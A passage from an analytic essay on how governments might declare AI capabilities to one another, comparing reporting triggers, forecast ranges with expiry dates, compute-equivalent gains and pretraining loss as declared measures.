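The criticism fits Google best, because Google's checks follow post-training, and is partly out of date for Anthropic. The paper attributes the fourfold and six-month tests to the July 2026 policy, but that version's section on timing contains neither. A report every three to six months should also eventually take a new scaffold into account. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recognise OpenAI's rule on internal agents as a partial exception.

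Their main argument is about how far a system can improve while its weights stay frozen. Imagine an agent that revises a piece of work in rounds, and give the work a quality score between 0 and 1. Call the starting quality *V*₀, the gain in each round *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, and the highest quality the agent can reach *B*. The gains together cannot exceed the room available:

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*₀

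For instance, if the work starts at 0.62 and the ceiling is 0.90, the agent can gain 0.02 per round for at most 14 rounds. With a fixed ceiling, gains must eventually shrink towards zero. They could stay above some minimum forever only if the ceiling kept rising, which is impossible when the maximum score is 1.

The ceiling may rise for a while even though the model is frozen. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a better scaffold can bring new solutions within reach of the same model. In their example, an agent is stuck because a software test fails unpredictably. It writes a script to isolate the fault and keeps the script for later rounds, so it can check repairs that it could not check before. They also assume that every set of weights has an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold can lift.

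If both assumptions hold, a frozen model must eventually stop improving, but it may first improve a lot, and in jumps. Country B could then infer from an unchanged fingerprint that a limit exists, but not where it is or how close Country A is to it. Nobody has directly tested either assumption, though better scaffolds have raised scores on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, which makes the first one plausible.

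The paper's experiment tested how current agents revise code. An agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software faults from SWE-bench Lite, a public benchmark. The researchers used two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Between rounds, they showed the agent either nothing from its last attempt, the attempt itself, or the attempt and a list of the tests it still failed. They ran each combination of fault, model and feedback five times, for a total of 1,650 runs.

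The agent's score on a task was the share of software tests that its code passed. The average gain in the best score so far shrank each round, from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for Haiku. A fixed ceiling would produce this pattern, but so could the experiment's design. The agent stopped working on a task once it had solved it, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks, and the solved tasks stayed in the average with a gain of zero.

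The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. More importantly for reporting triggers, the agent had the same tools throughout, so the results provide no evidence about what a rewritten scaffold would do.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. The amount of code changed usually fell from one saved version to the next, much as it did in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed. People tend to make the big changes first when they edit anything, so a fixed ceiling isn't needed to explain the decline.

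The paper acknowledges that the decisive test was not run. This test would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds: no tools, then the ability to run tests, then code search as well, and finally the ability to write tools and keep them for later rounds. If a richer scaffold let the model solve tasks that it could not solve in many attempts with a poorer one, that would support the hypothesis. If the set of solvable tasks stayed the same, an inspector who checked only the weights would miss nothing by ignoring these scaffolds.

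Two governments can include scaffolds in a rule without waiting for that result. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, already records a scaffold as a set of files that list its tools and steps. Country A could declare a fingerprint of those files alongside the model's. This would reveal a rewritten scaffold, but not a tool that the agent wrote for itself during the test, because such a tool could extend the agent's abilities without changing the declared files.

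### How much a threshold improves on a calendar

The advantage of triggers depends on how scores move. Suppose that Country A's true score wanders unpredictably, as likely to fall as to rise, with variance *s*² per month. After *t* months, the squared gap between the true score and the last declared one is *s*²*t* on average. If Country A reports every *h* months, without delay, this grows from zero to *s*²*h* and then starts again, so the mean squared error is

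*s*²*h*/2

Country A could instead report whenever the gap reaches a threshold *D* in either direction. A wandering score takes *D*²/*s*² months on average to move that far, so a threshold of *D* = *s*√*h* produces one report every *h* months on average, the same rate as calendar reporting.

Each report sets the gap back to zero, and the next report comes as soon as the gap reaches *D*. The gap is therefore close to zero much of the time and close to *D* very little of it. If we plot how much time it spends at each value, we get a triangle with its peak at zero and its corners at −*D* and *D*. The mean square of such a distribution is *D*²/6, and so the mean squared error is

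*s*²*h*/6

This is a third of the mean squared error of calendar reporting, for the same number of reports. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002) derived the result in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue Sampling for First Order Stochastic Systems*. With *s* = 4 points and *h* = 6 months, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 6.9 points with calendar reporting and 4.0 points with a reporting threshold of 9.8 points. Country A would have to report every two months to match the threshold's accuracy on a calendar.

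But AI scores mostly rise, and if they rise steadily, the threshold loses its advantage. If a score rises by two points every month, a 12-point threshold triggers a report every six months, with the same errors as a six-monthly calendar. Under either rule, Country B could estimate the current score more accurately by adding two points a month to the last declared score. If both governments accepted such a forecast, Country A could report only when its score strayed too far from it. The threshold would then regain its threefold advantage, provided that departures from the forecast were unpredictable.

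Triggered reports have an even greater advantage over scheduled ones when scores jump suddenly. Suppose Country A's score changes only when it finishes a new model, which happens at random about once every six months and adds 13 points. If reports take two weeks to arrive, the typical error is about 13 points if the country reports every six months and about 4 points if it reports each new model as soon as it is finished.

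These comparisons count reports but not tests. Country A has to keep testing to know when its score has crossed a threshold, and the formula assumes that it tests continuously. With monthly tests, it might run twelve tests a year to send two reports, whereas reporting every six months needs only two tests. If Country A runs twelve tests anyway, it could report all twelve results. In the wandering example, that would reduce the typical error to 2.8 points, which is lower than the threshold achieves even with continuous testing.

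A threshold is therefore worth having only if reporting is a greater burden than testing. It probably isn't for a company that publishes its results, but it may be for rival governments, because officials have to clear each report and each one reveals something about national capabilities.

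## Declaring a range with an expiry date

If reports are due only on fixed dates or after triggers, Country B has to rely on an old score until the next report arrives. Both governments expect the score to rise in the meantime, so Country A could also declare how high it might go before a stated date. The declaration would lapse after that date.

Country A is better placed than Country B to make this forecast, because its engineers know which scaffolds they are working on and how much the last one helped. An expiry date also helps if Country A stops reporting. Without one, officials in Country B may keep using the old figure because they have no newer one. Once a range has expired, they know that it is no longer valid and that they must find another source.

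### The rule step by step

The points that Country A adds to its score for expected gains are the allowance. For Heron 4, the rule would work like this:

1. Country A tests Heron 4 on 1 March and gets 62%.
2. It adds an allowance of 13 points and declares a range of 62% to 75%. It aims for such ranges to hold four times out of five.
3. It sets the expiry date at 1 November. The next test is on 1 September, but the result may take two months to arrive, so the allowance has to cover eight months.
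4. On 1 September it re-tests Heron 4 with the newest methods. The archived March copy scores 71% with the scaffold from June. The copy that Country A retrained in August scores 78%.
5. It reports the gap between forecast and result. The archived copy is inside the range, and the retrained copy is 3 points above it.
6. It adjusts the next allowance.

Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as the same model. If models are identified by fingerprint, only the 71% counts and the forecast held. If the declaration covers everything that Country A builds on the same pretrained model, the forecast failed. The broader definition is more useful to Country B, because further training can take only weeks. Reporting both results would also show how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the training. Neither definition covers Heron 5, so the governments would still need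 a trigger for new models.

A simple formula could set the next allowance. Country A might raise it by 4 points after each miss and lower it by 1 point after each success. If the range fails *m* times in *N* reports, the allowance changes by 4*m* − (*N* − *m*), or 5*m* − *N*. Rearranging gives the share of failures:

*m*/*N* = 1/5 + (change in allowance)/(5*N*)

Scores can't exceed 100%, so the allowance can't rise or fall forever, and the last term shrinks towards zero as reports accumulate. In the long run the range fails one time in five, however uneven progress is. But this may take years to hold, because an allowance that starts 10 points too high takes ten successful reports to correct, which is five years at two reports a year.

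### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) argues for leaving room for later gains. It reviews techniques that improve a model after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and sorts them into five kinds. The table gives one example of each. The paper's "scaffolding" category is narrower than the usual meaning of the term because it leaves out tools and prompts.

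| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several approaches and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
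| Choosing solutions | A trained checker rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | 10% | Unchanged |

Five points on one test may mean more than five points on another, so Davidson and colleagues converted every improvement into training computation. They take a model trained with computation *C* and compare its scores with and without the enhancement. Then they estimate *C*′, the training computation the model would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

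The estimates involved no new experiments and came mostly from published cases in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. On a set of mathematical word problems, for instance, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights and a checker beat the plain version with 175 billion. The larger model took about 26 times as much computation to train, so the checker's gain was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training computation.

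Most of the gains that could be estimated in the study were more than 5 times, and many were more than 20 times, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and took part in the study, published an article of the same title that summarises the gains as 5 to 20 times.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their technique looks best. Some of the larger models were trained on too little data for their size, which made extra computation look less useful and the enhancement look more useful. With data from better-trained models, the estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning fell from over 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate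 was meaningless.

A huge gain may therefore mean only that extra computation barely helps on that test. One calculation method gave a gain of 1.2 million for cleaned data combined with majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues found some of these figures implausible. The measure makes no sense for many agent tasks, because no plain model can do them, however much training it has had.

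The gain can also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function of training computation and notes that it can appear to grow over time simply because models are getting larger. An allowance based on small models may be wrong for a large one.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers treat a measured capability as a minimum and consider a "safety buffer", like the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A developer with a buffer applies its safeguards before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous, for example by lowering the success rate at which a task counts as passed. Davidson and colleagues were writing about companies' own decisions, so a range that one government declares to another is an adaptation of their proposal.

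### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Less than a year after OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining computation to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several pairs of models and three maths and science tests, this compute-equivalent gain was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training computation.

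For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. This split depends on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. If it is roughly right, a re-test with the old inference budget could miss much of the improvement. The allowance would also have to differ from test to test, because about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points.

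Post-training has also grown from a small finishing step into a major part of development. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift from larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI prioritized scaling post-training for GPT-5 because it brought better returns. The figure of less than 1% is therefore out of date for the largest gains.

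*RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training alone and names GPT-4o as the base of o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Epoch AI is less sure and thinks o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1. If SemiAnalysis is right, an allowance for everything built on GPT-4o would have had to cover several generations of products.

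### From computation to points

To use a compute-equivalent gain in a declaration, Country A has to convert it into points on the test. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, the formula is

allowance = slope × log₁₀(gain)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. A fivefold gain is then worth 10 × log₁₀(5), or about 7 points, and a 20-fold gain is worth 10 × log₁₀(20), or about 13 points. Heron 4's allowance of 13 points is therefore based on a 20-fold gain.

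Real slopes vary from test to test. On one maths test that Davidson and colleagues used, one model scored 52% and another, with about 200 times more pretraining computation, scored 72%, which is 8.7 points per tenfold increase in computation. At that slope, 5-fold and 20-fold gains would add 6 and 11 points.

The straight line overestimates gains near the top of the scale. If the relationship is an S-shaped curve with the same slope at 62%, a 20-fold gain adds about 12 points to a score of 62% but only about 4 to a score of 90%. Governments would need the curve for each test, but few dangerous-capability tests have results from enough comparable models to draw one.

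### A yearly rate from past enhancements

One way to choose the gain is to estimate how quickly enhancements have added up in the past. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried this for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They wanted to forecast how much more capable a stolen or openly released model would become as people found better ways to use it. Country B needs much the same forecast for a declared model.

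They took Davidson and colleagues' estimates, added others, and adjusted each to an imaginary average task. They then had to decide how well the techniques combine. For instance, they assigned a gain of 26 to putting worked examples in the prompt and a gain of 3 to step-by-step reasoning. Because the two overlap, they multiplied 26 by the square root of 3 and got 45.

Lifland and colleagues' totals for the five kinds of enhancement by October 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which multiply to about 860 million. They discounted all but the largest, raising the second-largest to the power 0.6, the third to 0.36, and so on, which reduced the product to roughly 45,000.

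The estimated trend over time was a tenfold gain per year, with a range of about 4 to 40 times under other defensible discounts. On the invented slope, the central estimate gives an eight-month allowance of 7 points, and the range gives 4 to 11. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously, since much of it rests on guesswork. They also recommended that future work focus mostly on trends in the scores themselves, because compute-equivalent gains are hard to interpret over long periods.

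They expected diminishing returns too, since no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Research on reinforcement learning somewhat supports the idea of a ceiling. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that such training mostly refines reasoning patterns from pretraining, and observed no new ones. But it is easy to set a ceiling too low. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model's accuracy seemed to level off at 30%, then rose to 41% after 2,000 more training steps.

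### A ceiling from pretraining computation

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how well the best post-trained models score for a given amount of pretraining computation, without using a yearly rate. For each of six public tests, they fit an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall on or below. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

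Zhang and colleagues used the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because the highest score can be a fluke. One modified version of a small Llama model scored 83% on a reasoning test, while the next-best version scored 36%. Such a result may come from leaked test questions, though the researchers did not investigate this one.

At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, the curve for MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, is at 56%. If Country A had a model pretrained with that much computation that scored 45%, it would declare a range of 45% to 56%. Country A could not lower the top of the range by testing badly, because the curve depends only on pretraining computation. However, it would have to reveal how much computation it had used, and Country B would have to believe that figure.

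Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the models from one period and checked them against models from the next, making three such comparisons up to March 2025. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models beat the curve more often than intended on hard maths problems and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions.

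An error of 2 points is large because only 2% of models should be above the curve. The averages in an unsigned re-analysis of the released data, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, imply that about 4.5% of newer models beat the curve on the two less stable tests, more than twice the intended share, and only about 0.6% on the other four.

Zhang and colleagues also evaluated 2,400 models from April 2024 to March 2026 that were not in the original data. On most tests, the best scores stayed within the old curves, but some models again exceeded them in maths. In a separate estimate, the maths score that a model with 13 billion weights could reach rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. Longer pretraining may explain part of this rise, because the estimate fixes the model's size but not its computation. Even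 so, an allowance based on the early data would have been useless.

These results support a ceiling for some tests, but they come mostly from open models that are smaller than the best systems. All models in the main comparison took the tests under one standard procedure, so the curves don't show how much a better scaffold might raise scores. A leading company is also likely to be better at post-training than most of the groups in the data. Among leading models, many of them closed, scores on hard science questions rose with computation, but scores on two maths tests did not show this pattern.

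Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, provides some evidence for forecasting the final score directly, as Zhang and colleagues do, rather than the gain from post-training. Duan compared eighteen post-training runs on two small base models and tried to predict which maths problems each run would improve. Measurements made before training explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy on the two models, but only 30% and 24% of the variation in gains.

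Duan found that the best predictor of which problems a new post-training run would improve was another post-trained version of the same base model. This supports basing allowances on re-tests of the declared model, although Duan did not predict the size of the total gain.

### Bargaining, surprises and cautious states

States may end up bargaining over the size of an allowance, because experts disagree about the rate of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements triple efficiency each year. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland puts all software progress at 6.3 times a year, less than the tenfold rate he and his co-authors gave for post-training alone. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk,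 estimates 16 to 60 times a year, measured across new models.

On the invented slope, these rates would justify an eight-month allowance of anywhere from 3 to 12 points. Country A could argue for the low end if it wanted to seem harmless, or the high end if it wanted to seem powerful.

The two governments could reduce the bargaining by agreeing on a formula that adjusts the allowance according to re-test results. Country A could still keep its allowance low by re-testing carelessly. To check for this, both governments could apply the newest methods to the same openly released model and compare the gains. This would be only a rough guide, since Duan found a correlation of just 0.25 between the problems that improved on one base model and those that improved on the other.

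A range may also fail to cover a jump that nobody foresaw. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards on an index that combines many tests. An eight-month allowance based on the earlier trend would have been about 5 points, but the real gain was 10. The index tracks new models rather than improvements to old ones, but a forecast of those improvements based on earlier enhancements would probably have missed reasoning training too.

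A bare score would have been even less accurate, since it includes no allowance. The greater danger is that officials in Country B treat the top of the range as a guarantee. The governments could guard against this by requiring Country A to report as soon as any test of the declared model exceeds the top of the range. Country B would then learn of the 78% score soon after the August retraining, if Country A ran a test.

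The hardest objection to answer is that a declared range can overstate the capability of a cautious state's model. Suppose Country A decides for safety reasons to stop improving Heron 4. The model stays at 62%, but the declared range still reaches 75%, and military planners in Country B prepare for 75%. They may speed up their own programme in response to progress that Country A chose not to make. A ceiling based on computation has the same drawback, because it is equally high for a developer that has stopped and one that is working as fast as it can.

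Country A can limit the damage by always stating the measured score separately from the forecast. If later re-tests keep giving 62%, the allowance will shrink under the formula above, but by only one point each time. There is also a case for leaving the allowance high, because Country A could resume work within weeks and a thief who copied the model would not be bound by its restraint. If Country A wants credit for holding back, it will need evidence other than a capability score to show that it has stopped training.

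## Declaring pretraining loss instead of test scores

The hardest part of declaring a range is forecasting what post-training, scaffolds and larger inference budgets will add. Country A could avoid that forecast by declaring a figure that these improvements don't change. The main candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI published its record of this figure on 22 November 2026. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own, with a warning about relying on it.

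### How to calculate the loss

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Testers measure its loss on text that was not in its training data. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

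Suppose the text is "The museum opens at nine and closes at five." The table shows invented probabilities for its last four tokens.

| Token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| closes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| at | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| five | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| full stop | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The logarithms add up to 3.22, so the loss is 3.22/4, or 0.80. Perplexity expresses the same result as *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better base model might give the four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.50, which would lower the loss to 0.63.

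Say that the base model under Heron 4 has a loss of 0.80 on a text that both governments accept. The new scaffold in June doesn't change this figure, because the test uses no scaffold. The model reads the text and software records the probabilities. A larger inference budget doesn't change it either, since the model makes no repeated attempts and does no reasoning before it predicts. The reinforcement learning in August changes only a copy of the weights, and the loss is measured on the base model that Country A archived before any post-training. The loss is therefore 0.80 in March, June and August, while the test score rises from 62% to 71% to 78%.

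The declaration also becomes simpler, because Country A no longer has to describe a scaffold or an inference budget. Country B can stop wondering whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Pachocki's case for a shared measure

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a token the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂(*p*) bits to store. The four tokens above would take about 4.6 bits in total, and a better predictor would need fewer. Pachocki therefore thinks progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI, and he proposes loss as a metric "to compare between model developers" and to inform shared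 safety standards.

OpenAI measured its base models' loss on internal code that it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models are below 0.8, and Pachocki connects some results in mathematics with an unnamed model at around 0.76. On average (geometric mean), GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a 37% probability, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the unnamed model gave it 47%. Pachocki extrapolates to a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of roughly 50%, and says he doesn't know what abilities might appear at that level.

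He proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that no developer cross a limit until it has made concrete progress in understanding and monitoring how its models behave. Aubard notes that the post announces no signed agreement and no threshold that the industry has adopted. The post also does not suggest that governments report loss to each other. An objection to using loss for limits does not always apply to using it for declarations, or vice versa, because a limit would restrict what Country A may build, while a declaration would only inform Country B of what Country A has built.

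Loss has an advantage over training computation as a trigger because it also reflects better training methods, and that advantage is growing. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, including models that advanced the frontier.

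Pachocki concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare if their test texts differ, and that loss leaves out what a model gains by reasoning while in use. He also doesn't know the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text. It must be above zero because no model can predict every token, since the museum might just as well close at six. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would use up more than half of the remaining room for improvement if the minimum were 0.65, but about an eighth if it were 0.30. Country B would need to know roughly where the minimum lies to judge how much a small fall matters.

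### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), from a Japanese news site that uses Claude to write its articles, summarises them: loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the figure by changing how they organise training or format the evaluation, and a limit on loss would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

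Kaplan supports the first point by comparing loss with a capability index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. The losses and index scores in this table come from oaoage. The table gives no losses for the Claude models because the summary reports only that their three losses were nearly equal.

| Model | Release | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
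| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Similar | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | Similar | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Similar | 140 |

Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1 on its own index. Its o1 score matches Kaplan's, but its o3 score is about two points lower, so small differences in the table mean little. Kaplan's argument depends on much larger differences. GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a rival government that judged by loss alone would have ranked those two models in the wrong order.

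The release dates give a rough idea of how fast capability can rise while loss stays the same. From GPT-4o to o1, the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 15.5 points in seven months, or 2.2 points a month. From GPT-4o to o3, it rose by 2.0 points a month over eleven months. The three Claude models gained 10 points in eight months, or 1.2 points a month. If Country A had declared GPT-4o's loss in May 2024, the figure would still have been correct eight months later. But by then Country A would have had a system at least 15 points stronger, about as much as the best models now gain in a year.

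These rates are uncertain, partly because companies finish models some time before they release them. Equal loss also doesn't prove that two products share a base model, since two models with different training data can predict a text equally well. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree about whether o3 was built on GPT-4o. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would be consistent with a different base model, but the published figures are too approximate to be conclusive. Country B could settle the question with a fingerprint of the base model's files.

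Kaplan also chose his examples to make a point, and they include the first reasoning models, which brought an unusually large gain. A broader sample gives a lower rate. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models with openly released weights from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the loss of its base model and its release date:

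index score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × years

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants, and *c* is the yearly gain in score at a fixed loss. The estimate of *c* is 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), or about 0.6 points a month. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress would have continued if their loss had never improved. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, but the fit used only 19 models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for leading companies' closed models.

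If it does hold, Country B could treat a declared loss much like a declared score, adding about 0.6 index points for each month since the base model's first tested release, or 4.6 points over eight months. But it would then be forecasting the effect of post-training, which using loss was supposed to make unnecessary.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A rival government that received an accurate loss figure every six months would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress.

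In the Heron example, pretraining loss would reflect none of the 16 points that Heron 4 gained after March. It might reflect the 13 points that Heron 5 added, but only if Country A pretrained a new base model for it. Loss goes out of date more slowly than a test score mainly because it leaves out much of what changes.

### How to make a loss look higher or lower

Kaplan's second objection applies to declarations as well as limits. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

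In a less obvious trick, Country A could add a meaningless token to the vocabulary and train the base model to give it a 10% probability at every step. Every real token's probability would fall by a tenth, which would raise the loss by −ln(0.9), or 0.105. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Country A's software could ignore the extra token when running the model, so performance would be unaffected. An inspector who saw the individual probabilities would notice this, but the average loss alone would not reveal it.

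Country A could also end pretraining early, declare the loss at that point, and teach the model the rest in a later stage under another name. To prevent this, two governments would have to define where pretraining ends, which is hard because developers can divide training into stages however they like. If Country A wanted to look stronger than it was, it could let the model train on the test text.

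Kaplan's third objection, that developers would turn to reinforcement learning, applies mainly to limits. A declaration forbids nothing, so Country A would have less reason to change how it trains. But if Country B reacted to each fall in loss by speeding up its own programme, Country A would have some reason to avoid such falls by keeping the same base model and putting its effort into reinforcement learning. Ivanov's result suggests that Country A would still make about half its usual progress this way, and perhaps more if it moved its researchers and computers from pretraining to the later stages.

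### The fall in loss since early 2026

Even as a measure of base models, loss has started to go out of date quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

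With a six-month interval and a two-month lag, Country B's newest figure can be eight months old. At the earlier rate, the true loss would by then be about 0.015 lower than the declared loss. At the later rate, it would be 0.10 lower, again more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In practice, the error would be zero until Country A finished a new base model and would then appear all at once, so a rule for reporting loss would need a trigger for new base models, just as a rule for scores does.

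The exact speed is uncertain because few of the models date from after the break. METR has since put the increase at four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps partly because its loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

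The cause of the fast fall is also disputed. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up, and that it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power in quick succession. If so, the fast fall should end once OpenAI has used up that backlog. The steadier decline at Anthropic fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Two governments choosing a reporting interval would be wise not to assume that either the old rate or the new one will continue.

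Techkoll reports that METR researchers looked for a matching break in both Epoch AI's capability index and METR's own and found none. They suggest that models differ in how efficiently they turn additional output tokens into better answers. Progress in that skill can raise test results while loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on it. METR published this as a tentative note rather than a full report. If the explanation is right, a sudden fall in declared loss could alarm Country B even though Country A's systems were improving no faster than before.

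机器之心 describes Anthropic charts that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A declaration that covered only released models would have left it out, whether it reported loss or capability scores.

### What a common test text would require

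OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. Loss is lower on easier text, so 0.80 from one company and 0.90 from the other would not show whose model predicts better. According to oaoage, Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared.

Even if both companies used the same text, the figures would not be comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) gives this as a practical reason against using perplexity as a threshold. Suppose a second model divides the end of the museum sentence into two long tokens instead of four short ones but gives the whole phrase the same probability. The logarithms still add up to 3.22, but the average per token is 1.61 instead of 0.80, even though the two models predicted the phrase equally well.

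Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. The phrase has 15 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so both models have a loss of 0.21 per character. Ivanov adjusted his figures in a similar way. The same problem can distort a single company's record. Thezvi notes that OpenAI split text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens were longer, GPT-4o's loss would look too high beside GPT-4's, and part of the flat stretch before 2026 would be an artefact of the change.

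The text must also be new to every model that takes the test. Ivanov used only material that appeared after all of his models' training data had been collected. Two governments could go further by waiting until Country A has sent the fingerprint of its finished base model, then picking text published after that day, which the model could not have seen. A new text may be harder or easier than the last one, so to measure a trend, Country A would also have to run its previous base model on the new text and report both results.

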